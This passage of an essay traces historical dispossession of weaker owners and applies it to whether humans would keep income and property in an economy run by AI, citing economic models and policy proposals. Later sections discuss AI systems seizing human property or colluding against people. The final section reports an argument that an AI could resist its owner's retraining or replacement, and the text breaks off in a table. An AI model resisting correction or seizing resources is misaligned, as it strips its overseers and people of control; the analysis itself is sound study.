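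The army's role is harder to prove, because so much else changed at the same time. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, railways crossed the Plains, and settlers reached peoples whose land rights outsiders found harder to identify. Congress also ended treaty-making in 1871 because the House of Representatives resented having to pay for agreements that only the Senate could approve, a dispute that had little to do with warfare.

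Counting treaties as trade is a more serious problem. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the nation's land in the southeast. The Cherokee government rejected it, but in 1838 soldiers forced the people west, and thousands died. The count includes this treaty among the peaceful trades. Kades argues that the government usually mixed payment with bribes, bluffs and threats rather than choosing between raid and trade, and that it benefited from disease and from settlers who killed off the game. In the example, if hunting collapses and the land is worth only 40 coins to its owners, a 45 percent chance of keeping it is worth 18 coins. That is less than the cost of fighting, so they would give up the land for nothing.

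In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's (2020) model, presented in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, settlers can use violence before they make an offer, and they do so because it lowers the price. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, studied treaty terms and also concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less. So the model explains the price of land better than it explains the choice between buying and fighting.

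### What was left

Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, measured how much land tribes lost in total across what are now the 48 contiguous US states. They used treaties, court records, federal archives and tribes' own publications to find the counties where each tribe once had territory, then compared those counties with the land that the federal and state governments recognise as tribal today.

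Tribes once had a documented presence across about 7 million square kilometres. They now have a recognised presence on about 427,000, a fall of 93.9 percent. The fall is 98.9 percent if land used by several tribes is counted once for each tribe. About 42 percent of the tribes have no recognised land, and the rest hold an average of 2.6 percent of their former area.

These figures are approximate. They count a whole county as a tribe's land even if the tribe used only one corner of it, which exaggerates how much the tribe once had. Two other errors understate the loss. The records miss some tribes, and the modern total includes large parts of Oklahoma where other people now own most of the land. The loss would still be large after any plausible correction.

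The replacement land also gets about 23 percent less rain than the land it replaced and is 19 percent less likely to lie over oil and gas. However, it is lower and less rugged, which may suit farming.

The government did pay for much of the land it took. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* gives a total of some $800 million by the twentieth century. That is about 50 cents an acre over the area that Farrell and colleagues found tribes had lost. For much of the nineteenth century, the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre when it resold land.

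### One lawful buyer

Part of that gap came from a rule about who could buy. Land companies had bought large tracts from the Illinois and Piankashaw nations in 1773 and 1775, and William McIntosh later bought land in the region from the federal government. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court upheld McIntosh's title. Chief Justice John Marshall held that, after European discovery, Native nations kept a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the United States. The University of Minnesota Law Library notes that the decision is still good law.

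Kades uses an example based loosely on historical figures to show how allowing only one lawful buyer kept land prices low. Two buyers each want land that they can resell for $3 an acre. If they agree not to compete, they can buy it for 2 cents an acre. But each is tempted to outbid the other and take all the land, so they end up paying $1 an acre. With only one lawful buyer, there is no competing bid and the price stays at 2 cents.

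Defenders of the rule can say that it protected tribes from dishonest land companies, which were a real danger. Kades answers that the government could have prevented fraud by auctioning land on the tribes' behalf and giving them the money. The tribes kept the right to refuse a sale, but the government was their only buyer and also commanded the army.

Even the tribes' right of occupancy weakened. Singer, in *Indian Title*, compares two Supreme Court opinions. In 1835 the Court called this right as sacred as white owners' title. In 1955, in a case about Alaskan timber, it said that occupancy was "not a property right" unless Congress had recognised it, so the government could take the land without paying.

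### Rich on paper

Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the US government began to divide reservations into individual plots, a policy called allotment. It opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Once owners were free to sell their plots, many also lost them to unpaid taxes, debt or fraud. Farrell and colleagues cite the usual estimate that tribes lost 90 million acres through allotment.

The Osage did better at first. They had bought their reservation in what became Oklahoma, and when Congress divided the surface among them in 1906, they kept the minerals underneath as common property. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a headright, an equal share of the income. In 1923, during the oil boom, the tribe took in about $30 million, or more than $13,000 a share, when a typical American worker earned well under $2,000 a year.

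Many Osage could not spend this money freely. Federal officials treated most people of full Osage descent as incompetent, and county judges gave them guardians, usually local white businessmen or lawyers. A 1921 law limited adults without a certificate of competency to $1,000 a quarter. Some guardians charged large fees for little work, or sold their wards goods from their own shops at inflated prices. According to one government estimate, guardians had stolen at least $8 million by 1925.

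Christopher Stone wanted courts to appoint guardians for rivers and remove guardians who did the job badly. The Osage had that arrangement, but the judges belonged to the same small circle as the guardians. Heirs could also be a danger. In the early 1920s, the cattleman William Hale arranged the murders of several relatives of his nephew's Osage wife so that their headrights would pass to her, giving his nephew access to them. Investigators counted at least two dozen suspicious Osage deaths. In 1925 Congress barred people who weren't Osage from inheriting headrights from anyone of at least half Osage descent.

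### Sixteen cousins and an auction

Black farmers in the United States owned about 16 million acres in 1910, much of it bought by people born in slavery or by their children. By 1997 they had lost about nine tenths of it. In *Black Land Loss* (2022), Dania Francis and colleagues used farm census data on acreage and land values to estimate that the loss since 1920 had cost about $326 billion, including the returns the land could have earned.

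Some Black families lost land to mobs. In 2001 the Associated Press documented 107 takings of Black-owned land, more than half of them violent. Families could also lose land through the courts. Many Black farmers distrusted local lawyers or couldn't afford them, and died without a will. All their heirs then owned the land jointly, and in most states any co-owner could ask a judge to order a sale.

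Suppose sixteen cousins share a farm worth $160,000. A speculator can legally buy it for half its value. He buys one cousin's share for $5,000 and asks for a sale. The others can't raise much cash quickly, because banks seldom lend against a shared title, and he wins the auction at $80,000. As a co-owner he gets a sixteenth of that back, which offsets what he paid for the share, so the farm costs him $80,000 in all. The other fifteen cousins get $5,000 each for shares worth $10,000.

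Lenders also contributed to these losses. The Department of Agriculture made loans through county committees that often refused Black farmers or paid them late, which could make them miss a planting season. The government settled a class action over this, *Pigford v. Glickman*, in 1999 and paid roughly $1 billion.

The $326 billion measures all the wealth that Black farm families lost, and only part of it was taken from them. Families also lost land because millions of Black southerners moved to cities for better wages and to escape segregation, and because small farms of every kind were failing. To estimate how much was taken, researchers would have to trace sales deed by deed and compare the prices with those that white neighbours got.

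### Ninety days

Uganda's Asians lost their property in three months. Most descended from people who had come from India under British rule. They made up about 1 percent of the population but owned much of the country's trade and industry. In August 1972 President Idi Amin, who had taken power in a coup, gave those without Ugandan citizenship 90 days to leave. Officials rejected many people's proof of citizenship, and soldiers harassed others until they left too. More than 50,000 people left with almost no money, about 28,000 of them for Britain. The state gave away more than 5,000 firms, farms and estates, many to soldiers and Amin's supporters.

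Uganda needed these businesses, and the new owners often could not run them. Sugar production had almost stopped by the early 1980s. But an officer who received a shop worth 100 coins and ran it so badly that its value fell to 40 was still 40 coins better off, while customers and workers bore most of the loss. Other Ugandan shop owners, like the American miners who drove foreigners off their claims, had little reason to fear that they would be next.

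### Owners who kept or recovered something

In Michigan in the late 1830s, officials urged Native communities to move west. Most refused, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought with money from earlier treaties. Their refusal probably worked because few settlers wanted the land. Prospectors had discovered gold on Cherokee land in Georgia, but not on this land.

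The Lakota and their allies fought the US Army for two years and won the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, which guaranteed them the Black Hills "in perpetuity" (Atlanta History Center, 2020). Six years later an army expedition found gold there, and in 1877 Congress took the hills. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $105 million, but the Lakota have refused the money because they want the land.

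Maine's Passamaquoddy and Penobscot did better, without using force. A 1790 law, part of the same policy that later kept prices down in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, voided any purchase of Native land that the federal government had not approved. Massachusetts, which then included Maine, ignored it. In the 1970s the two tribes, with only a few thousand members, claimed nearly two thirds of the state. Federal courts took the claim seriously, and towns found it hard to borrow while ownership of the land was in doubt. In 1980 Congress settled the claim for $81.5 million, most of it to buy land. Although the tribes could not have driven anyone out, they could withhold the clear title that every other owner in the area needed.

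Uganda's Asians also recovered property. A 1982 law allowed them to file claims, and after 1986 President Yoweri Museveni's government, which wanted investment and foreign loans, returned thousands of buildings and businesses.

### Usefulness, votes and allies

Being useful helped owners only when the people who could take their property would have felt the loss. French traders in North America depended on Native trappers for furs, and Kades suggests that this is why the French fought them less than did British colonists, who wanted cleared land for farming. Uganda's Asians were at least as useful to their country, but Amin and his officers could profit from expelling them. Twenty years later the government needed investors, and the expelled Asians recovered some of their property because they had skills and money to offer.

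How well a vote protects owners is harder to judge. Most southern states kept Black citizens from voting until 1965, and Congress did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924, after most of their land losses. Yet Black farmers kept losing land for decades after they could vote. Their representatives helped persuade Congress to waive the time limit on old discrimination claims in 1998, but most of the farms were gone by the time compensation came. More than twenty states have since changed the law on inherited land so that the other heirs can buy out a speculator at an appraised price. If such laws had existed in 1920, votes might look like much better protection.

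Allies matter in nearly every recovery. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, supporters who make resistance easier reduce violence and raise the price settlers pay. But alliances can also lead to the loss of land. After the Civil War, the federal government forced the Cherokee, Chickasaw and three other nations to give up land because they had signed treaties with the Confederacy, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Native Americans in the Civil War*.

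The form of ownership also mattered. The Osage offer a good comparison because the same people held two kinds of property in the same place. Individuals owned the surface land and could sell or lose it, and most of it passed to non-Osage owners. The tribe owned the minerals jointly, no member could force a sale, and the tribe still owns them. But shared ownership did not protect the sixteen cousins, because the holder of a single share could force an auction of the whole farm. Shared ownership also did not protect the Osage's income once a guardian received it.

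All these cases are famous for how they ended, so they are a poor sample. Owners who were left alone leave few records, so the list probably overstates how often the weak lose what they have. A fairer test would take every property-owning minority in a set of countries in, say, 1900, record its votes, allies and main assets, and check whether it still owned those assets fifty years later.

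## Would owning capital keep humans as paying customers?

People can lose their market voice even if nobody takes their property, because what they own may stop earning money. Most people's main asset is their capacity to work. Under full automation, they might need another income to pay for food and housing, and capital could provide it if they owned any. Whether an economy run by AI would respect human property is a separate question, and this section assumes for now that it would.

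### Why the labor share would fall

By the traditional rule of thumb, about two thirds of income goes to labor and one third to capital. American workers now get less than two thirds. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, puts capital's share as high as 44 percent in American businesses outside farming, which leaves 56 percent for labor.

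Most economic models of full automation predict that the labor share will fall towards zero. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumed that computers could do any kind of work given enough computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute would keep growing. Some work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Machines eventually take part in all of this work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold everything else back. From then on, a worker is worth as much as the compute that could replace her:

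wage = A × C,

where C is the compute needed to copy the most demanding work she can do, and A is the output from one more unit of compute.

Suppose it would take 10 units of compute to replace each of 100 workers, and each unit produces 5 coins' worth of output, so each worker earns 50 coins. If the economy has 1,000 units of compute, workers receive half of all income. With 9,000 units they receive 10 percent, and with 99,000 units 1 percent. Each worker still earns 50 coins because compute remains scarce enough that it is worth paying people to save some of it.

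Restrepo expects that some jobs will still be done only by people, perhaps in hospitality or live entertainment, but the cost of using a machine instead would limit what those jobs pay. He also shows that if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages would be at least as high as before. Otherwise, a group of workers could earn more by setting up on their own and producing things the old way. Individual workers could still lose a lot, especially those who were highly paid because no machine could do their job.

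The labor share might take a long time to collapse. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the low end of his range, eight billion people have about 8,000 times the capacity of those computers. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

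### A taste for human-made goods

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He doubts that parents would keep a sick child away from a much better machine doctor. But someone who buys a concert ticket may want to hear a person play, however well a robot could do it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell shows that even a mild taste of this kind could keep the labor share high. He supposes that a person's welfare, or utility, is

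u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods she consumes and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 to her welfare, and human-made goods no more than 1, so she could live well without any human-made goods at all. But each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. Machines can keep producing more, while the number of human performers stays fixed.

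If prices match what one more unit of each good adds, and L stays at 1, the labor share rises as machine-made goods become plentiful:

| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more machine-made unit | Value of one more human-made unit | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

Human-made goods are also a luxury in this model. When K is 5, someone with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buys none. Rich customers would therefore pay human performers, who could spend the money on machine-made food and housing.

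Trammell doubts that things will work out this way. One reason is time. A concert takes up an evening, and machines may offer something much better to do with it. He adjusts the formula to

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L,

where L is now the fraction of her time that a person spends on human-made goods and N is the quality of machine-made ones. Once N(1 − e^(−K)) is greater than 1, she spends no time on human-made goods, even if they are free.

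Other things, such as natural beaches and historical artifacts, will also remain scarce, and spending on them could grow instead. Governments may always want stronger armies than their rivals, however many robots they already have. Rich people may compete for status by owning the largest company, which takes no human labor if machines build the company's machines.

Trammell's most persuasive reason is that people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that everyone would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singing remains a tiny part of the economy. He also gives the example of original Coca-Cola, which fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth as companies invented other drinks.

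The soda comparison is weaker, because few people care who or what made their drink. Trammell accepts that a taste for human company might be stronger. People already pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play better. But total wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent of national output, so such work would have to grow enormously to support everyone. Even then, a few stars might take most of the money. A good test would be how much people still spend on human teachers, drivers and musicians once machines do these jobs better and almost for free.

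### Income follows ownership

Unless people strongly prefer human-made goods, most income would go to whoever owned the machines. According to Trammell and Patel, diminishing returns to capital kept this kind of inequality in check in the past. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. When rich people saved more and bought more hammers, each hammer earned less, and workers with plenty of tools earned more. If robots can swing the hammers, owners can keep adding robots and hammers without lowering their returns very much.

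Far fewer people own capital than have labor to sell. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42 percent held no stocks. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorer half own 1 percent. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for stocks. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

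Many people with modest wealth also own the wrong kind of asset. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house does not help produce chips or robots. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value therefore comes from the building and its neighbourhood rather than the land itself.

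The gap could also widen over time. Rich people tend to save more of their income, and they can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Such companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back by working.

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks this goes too far. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that the labor share reaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital grows faster than labor forever. Endless growth needs a high return, because better models quickly make AI hardware obsolete. If hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent for waiting, new machines must earn 33 percent a year, no matter how many already exist. If the return falls below that, investment only replaces old machines, and the capital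 share might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

Albrecht is right that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. But if it reached 80 percent, people who owned no capital would have to live on the other 20 percent or on transfers, so stopping short of 100 percent would help them only a little. He also says perfect substitution would make labor worthless. But in Restrepo's model, people and machines can substitute perfectly in each task, and people still earn what it would cost to replace them.

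Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that if machines can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it hardly matters who owns the robots. He also expects people to find new work, because people want things from other people. Americans found new work as farming fell from 81 percent of employment in 1810 to about 1 percent two centuries later.

In his first argument, Thompson overlooks the difference between what an economy can produce and what its poorest members can buy. In the farming example based on Coles and Hammond's model, a quarter of the farmers starved although the land could feed everyone. Very cheap goods would make gifts and transfers easier to afford, but somebody would still have to provide them. His argument about new work is better, but it depends on a taste for human-made goods, which Trammell doubts will be strong enough.

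### Who will buy the products?

A company loses money if it gives people the money to buy its products. Suppose it gives its customers 100 coins, and they spend them all in its shops on goods that cost 60 coins to make. The company gets its 100 coins back, but it is 60 coins worse off than if it had kept both the coins and the goods. This is a reason to doubt the view that companies will prevent mass poverty in their own interest because nobody could buy their products if everyone lost their jobs.

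*An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026) compares customers with nothing to trade to lions, which would gladly eat any food someone brought them but have nothing to give in return. AI companies could instead sell to one another. One might produce electricity, another might use it to make chips, and both could spend their earnings on growth. Human owners could also order what they wanted directly, without a mass market.

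In the short run, firms need customers. A carmaker with factories built to make family cars would lose money if families lost their wages. In a slump, a government could get idle factories working again by giving people money to spend. But owners would eventually replace those factories with ones that made goods for buyers who could still pay.

The lion comparison describes people who have nothing to sell. But someone who owns land or shares in a chip company has something buyers want. As long as the law protects her property and the property earns enough, she can remain a customer even if nobody needs her work.

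AI systems could become customers themselves. In ordinary economic models, firms earn profits for human owners, who decide what to consume. If an AI system owned capital and bought computing power for its own purposes, that spending would be consumption too. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, model an extreme case in which one AI entity owns all the capital, spends part of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. Humans receive only what the government collects in tax, and production keeps growing without any human purchases.

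### Richer, with a smaller share

People could become much richer and still lose influence over the economy. Suppose humans start with 99 percent of all wealth and AI systems with 1 percent. Human wealth grows by 3 percent a year and the AI systems' wealth by 10 percent:

| Years | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 25 | 2.1 times | 95% |
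| 50 | 4.4 times | 79% |
| 70 | 7.9 times | 50% |
| 100 | 19 times | 12% |
| 150 | 84 times | 0.5% |

The human share of capital can shrink even if AI systems are no better at investing. For example, both might earn 10 percent a year, while humans spend 7 percent of their wealth annually and the AI systems reinvest everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a similar economy, in which the human share shrinks towards zero even though AI systems respect human property.

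Humans could prevent this by spending less. If they spent only 1 percent of their wealth a year, it would grow by 9 percent, and after a century they would still hold about 97 percent of the total. But people with little wealth can't live on 1 percent of it, so most of the saving would have to come from the rich.

Someone 19 times richer can buy far more bread if the price stays the same, whatever her share of the world's wealth. But her market voice also depends on how much other buyers have to spend. When humans hold 12 percent of the world's wealth, companies may design most of their products for other customers.

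### When land and energy become expensive

A falling share of wealth matters most for things in fixed supply, such as land. In the example, total wealth grows 157-fold in a century, while humans become only 19 times richer. If spending on land grows as fast as total wealth and the supply of land stays fixed, rents also rise 157-fold. A household that spent 10 percent of its budget renting the land for its home and food would then need 82 percent of its budget for the same land. About four years later, the rent would exceed its whole budget.

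A household that owned its land would be safe from this, because it could stay or sell at an enormous profit. An ordinary house might therefore be a poor investment while land is plentiful but become valuable later for the land under it.

Scarce land also undermines Restrepo's argument that total wages can't fall. Workers who wanted to produce things in the old way would have to outbid the AI economy for fields and fuel. cousin_it imagines small animals offering a factory owner a bundle of twigs if he leaves them their water. He refuses because he can use the water to make goods worth more than the twigs.

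Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labor. But not everyone owns land. If the gain goes to landowners while wages fall, landless workers could end up like the landless farmers in Coles and Hammond's model.

There is little sign of such a squeeze so far. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5 percent of world income, and they see few signs of that share rising. They expect it to approach 100 percent only if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. A steady rise in that share, or staple foods becoming more expensive relative to ordinary incomes, would be an early warning.

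### Who would pay for transfers?

People without capital would depend on somebody else giving up income or property. A universal basic income gives everyone a regular payment. Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in companies, so that people live partly on their own dividends. The names of these schemes don't reveal who pays for them:

| Scheme | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
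| Basic income from a consumption tax | People who spend, especially the biggest spenders | It misses profits that owners or AI systems reinvest |
| Basic income from a capital tax | Owners, and workers if investment falls | Owners can save less or invest abroad |
| Basic income from a land tax | Landowners | It can't raise more than the land earns |
| Basic income from a tax on AI use | Users and owners of AI software | Software's share of income may shrink |
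| Capital grants | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys the shares | People may sell their shares |

Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes while humans still do most of the spending. Someone who saves pays the tax later, when she or her heirs spend the money, so a constant rate doesn't discourage saving. Such a tax works like a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. They estimate that replacing all current American taxes would take a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent.

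Suppose an owner earns 1,000 coins a year from capital and spends 400. A 20 percent tax on her capital income raises 200 coins. A 50 percent consumption tax, added to the price of what she buys, would also raise money, but it would raise nothing in a year when she reinvested everything. An AI system that spent only on its own growth might never pay the consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood turn to taxing capital directly for that case.

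They compare the AI entity's capital to a growing tree that humans can harvest. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 percent. Suppose the entity starts with 100 coins and has 110 a year later, after its own spending but before tax. A 4 percent tax gives humans 4.40 coins and leaves 105.60 to grow. A 10 percent tax gives them 11 coins but leaves only 99, so the capital shrinks and later payments fall. After about 14 years, the 4 percent tax brings in more each year than the 10 percent tax. People alive today therefore have a reason to prefer a higher rate than their descendants would want.

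Albrecht warns that capital taxes can hurt the workers they are supposed to help. If savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax, a 20 percent tax means capital has to earn 5 percent before tax. Savers will fund fewer machines until it does, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. This objection is serious while people still live mainly on wages but matters less once the labor share is very small, though slower growth would still leave less capital to tax.

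A tax on the use of AI software would raise less and less relative to the economy if Growiec and colleagues are right, although it looks like a more direct way to tax those who gain most from AI. They expect software to become abundant while the chips and robots that run it stay scarce, so the income would go mainly to the owners of the hardware.

They think capital grants would do the most to reduce inequality, because dividends would grow along with the capital stock. A basic income would keep up only if the government kept raising it, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby against that. A government could fund the grants by requiring large firms to transfer shares to a public fund, at the expense of existing shareholders. Trammell and Patel suggest a payment to every newborn, along with taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones.

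Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, or ownership would concentrate again. Native American families lost many of their individual plots once they could sell them, while the Osage kept the minerals they owned jointly. The restriction also limits the recipients' market voice, since they can spend their dividends but can't sell or withhold the capital.

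People in poor countries might get nothing from any of these schemes. Their economies have caught up partly by importing machines and methods that make underused workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines no longer need workers. A government can tax machines on its own territory, but most of the valuable machines may be elsewhere. Unless richer countries share the proceeds, people with neither capital nor a government that can tax it would have to rely on whatever they could still earn by working.

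## Would human property be respected in an economy run by AI?

People receive dividends, rents and basic incomes only while somebody enforces the rules behind them. Police officers, judges, soldiers and officials do that work now, and nearly all of them are human. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen to people's influence if AI systems took over these jobs and most others step by step.

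### Why economies and states have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies and governments broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It also happens because economies and governments need people. Companies have to pay their workers, so other companies make things for those workers to buy. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated and healthy, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey him.

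If machines do the work, people lose much of this influence. A strike can't hurt a company that has no human workers, and a ruler with robot police doesn't have to worry that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company that keeps human managers may lose customers to a faster rival, and a government that keeps human analysts may fall behind its enemies. Employers pay taxes on human workers and follow safety rules for them, but few such taxes or rules apply to software. Students may stop training for jobs that they expect to disappear, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. Companies that profit from the change can use the money to lobby against limits on it. The argument assumes that machines will become better or cheaper than people in nearly every role, including policing, and that governments will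 fail to agree on limits.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them is wealthy.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies produce more and more for AI buyers | AI buyers outbid people for land and energy, and some necessities disappear from the market |
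| Culture | People have plenty of art and company, but AI systems produce and select most of it | AI systems spread ideas that harm people, or a culture that people can't follow |
| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI advice that they can't check | Governments ignore people's needs and stop protests before they begin |

They compare relative disempowerment to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, but their cultures have little influence on the countries around them.

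Redistribution could protect people's incomes and still leave them with less power. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on that government instead of on employers. Those who live on the payment lose the leverage that workers have over an employer who cheats them, because they have no labor to withhold.

Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and need little from their citizens. The evidence on these states is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Qatar gives its citizens generous benefits but little political power. In Equatorial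 Guinea, the ruling family became rich from oil while most people stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and remains one. Institutions that exist before the money arrives seem to matter a lot. But all these governments still employ human soldiers and officials, so these cases can't show what would happen in a state without them.

### What a share certificate is worth

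A share in a company is an entry in a record that somebody else keeps. If the company owns a data centre, a shareholder can't physically take her part of it. If AI systems kept the records, judged disputes and guarded the building, she would depend on them to uphold her claim.

*Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Trammell and Patel's essay on capital, collects objections of this kind. It quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares showing a superintelligent AI a legal title with waving an index card at the sea. Mowshowitz adds that AI systems could keep respecting one another's property while taking ours.

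Growiec and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI systems respect human property at first but later come into conflict with people over land, energy or minerals. A sufficiently capable AI could then seize all the machines and set human incomes at any level, including zero. No tax or capital grant would help at that point, so their comparison of such policies assumes that people avoid this outcome.

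Owners can also lose influence without losing any property. When the Industrial Revolution began, landed families owned much of Europe's wealth and dominated most of its governments. But factories and railways made many of the new fortunes, and a landlord who understood wheat couldn't easily tell which cotton mill would succeed. Some mills started small and funded their growth from their own profits, so they never needed his money. Today, an index fund gives a saver a share of large listed companies but not of most young private ones, so she might also own no part of new AI-run businesses.

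Even a small leak of this kind adds up. Suppose the world's wealth doubles every ten years, and existing owners receive 80 percent of the new wealth while newcomers get the rest. If the original owners start with all 100 coins, ten years later they have 180 of 200, or 90 percent. The newcomers then count as existing owners too, so the original owners keep 90 percent of their previous share each decade. After a century they are 357 times as rich as they were, but they own only 35 percent of the total.

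The history of the landed families supports this prediction better than it supports the fear of seizure. Britain's House of Lords, long dominated by landowners, lost its veto over most laws in 1911. Yet the Grosvenor family, whose fields became Mayfair and Belgravia, is still among the richest in the country. The new industrialists relied on the same courts to protect their factories, so they had little reason to attack property in general.

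An owner also needs to know what her company is doing. Suppose she is entitled to half the profits of a company that earns 100 coins. If its managers report only 60, she receives 30 coins instead of 50. Today an auditor might notice. If the managers and the auditor were all AI systems, working too fast for any person to follow, she would have to trust the auditor. This would matter less if AI systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what people want, because an honest AI auditor would protect her better than a human one could.

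### Supporting people who don't work

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think that arguments like Kulveit's may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already makes large payments to people whose work employers don't value highly, including many who are old, disabled or destitute. These payments survive partly because taxpayers hold one another to the rules. A rich person who cheats on their taxes faces a legal system funded by other taxpayers, who keep paying because the same system would punish them if they stopped.

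Pensioners are an unusually favorable example, because they vote in large numbers, have usually worked, and receive their money from people who expect to grow old. The owner of a robot factory might never expect to need a basic income. Disabled people who have never been able to work are more like people with nothing to trade, and many rich countries support them too, though often not generously.

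The cost might also be very low. If total output grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would equal everything the world produces today. Even a government with little sympathy for the poor might pay that much. This argument holds only if AI systems obey human governments, because otherwise sympathy between people would no longer determine who gets what. It doesn't require the AI systems to be divided among themselves.

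### Would AI systems protect one another's property?

Human property might survive even if AI systems cared nothing for people. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi (2026) considers why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, so people would stop investing. Production collapsed in a similar way in Russia when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops after 1918.

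AI systems that owned property could reason in the same way. If some of them took human land, the others might fear that they would be next. This is the repeated game that protects a frail homeowner from her stronger neighbours, with AI systems in the neighbours' place. For it to work, there must be many AI systems that need rules to deal with one another. Assadi sees three ways it could fail:

- **A single AI gets far ahead.** It would have no equals whose reaction it needed to fear. Assadi put the chance of a sudden leap driven by AI improving its own software at 5 to 10 percent, while calling the underlying data very noisy.
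- **AI systems coordinate so well that they don't need property.** He expects them to cooperate better than people do, but not perfectly. They may still hide what they can do, and they may be unable to prove that they will keep a promise.
- **They agree to protect AI owners and nobody else.** He doubts this because he expects people and AI systems to work together in many mixed organisations, so a conflict would be more likely to divide those organisations from one another.

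The biggest weakness in Assadi's case is that AIs could agree to protect only property owned by AIs. They could single people out much as American gold miners singled out foreigners, and the line between people and machines would be at least as clear. Assadi points out that a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, though Amazon is far better organised. But a human government protects the ice cream seller, and Amazon's managers have to obey it.

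A better reply is that AI systems may become obsolete too. If newer models keep overtaking older ones, an older model has reason to oppose any rule that lets the strong take from owners who are no longer useful. The young protect the property of the old for a similar reason. Researchers could test part of this by letting AI agents of unequal strength trade in a simulated economy. If the agents seized the property of one labelled group and the other agents then invested less, that would support Assadi's theory. However, agents might behave differently when the stakes were real.

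### Rights as a safeguard

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AI systems to own property, but they rely on trade between people and AI. Under current law, a company owns its AI and can shut it down or retrain it at will. Suppose an AI shares only 40 percent of its owner's goals. The owner would rather replace it with one that shares 80 percent, so the AI has a reason to resist, which gives the owner a reason to act first.

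They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off at peace but each does better by attacking. In an invented version, the payoffs are as follows, with the human side's first:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
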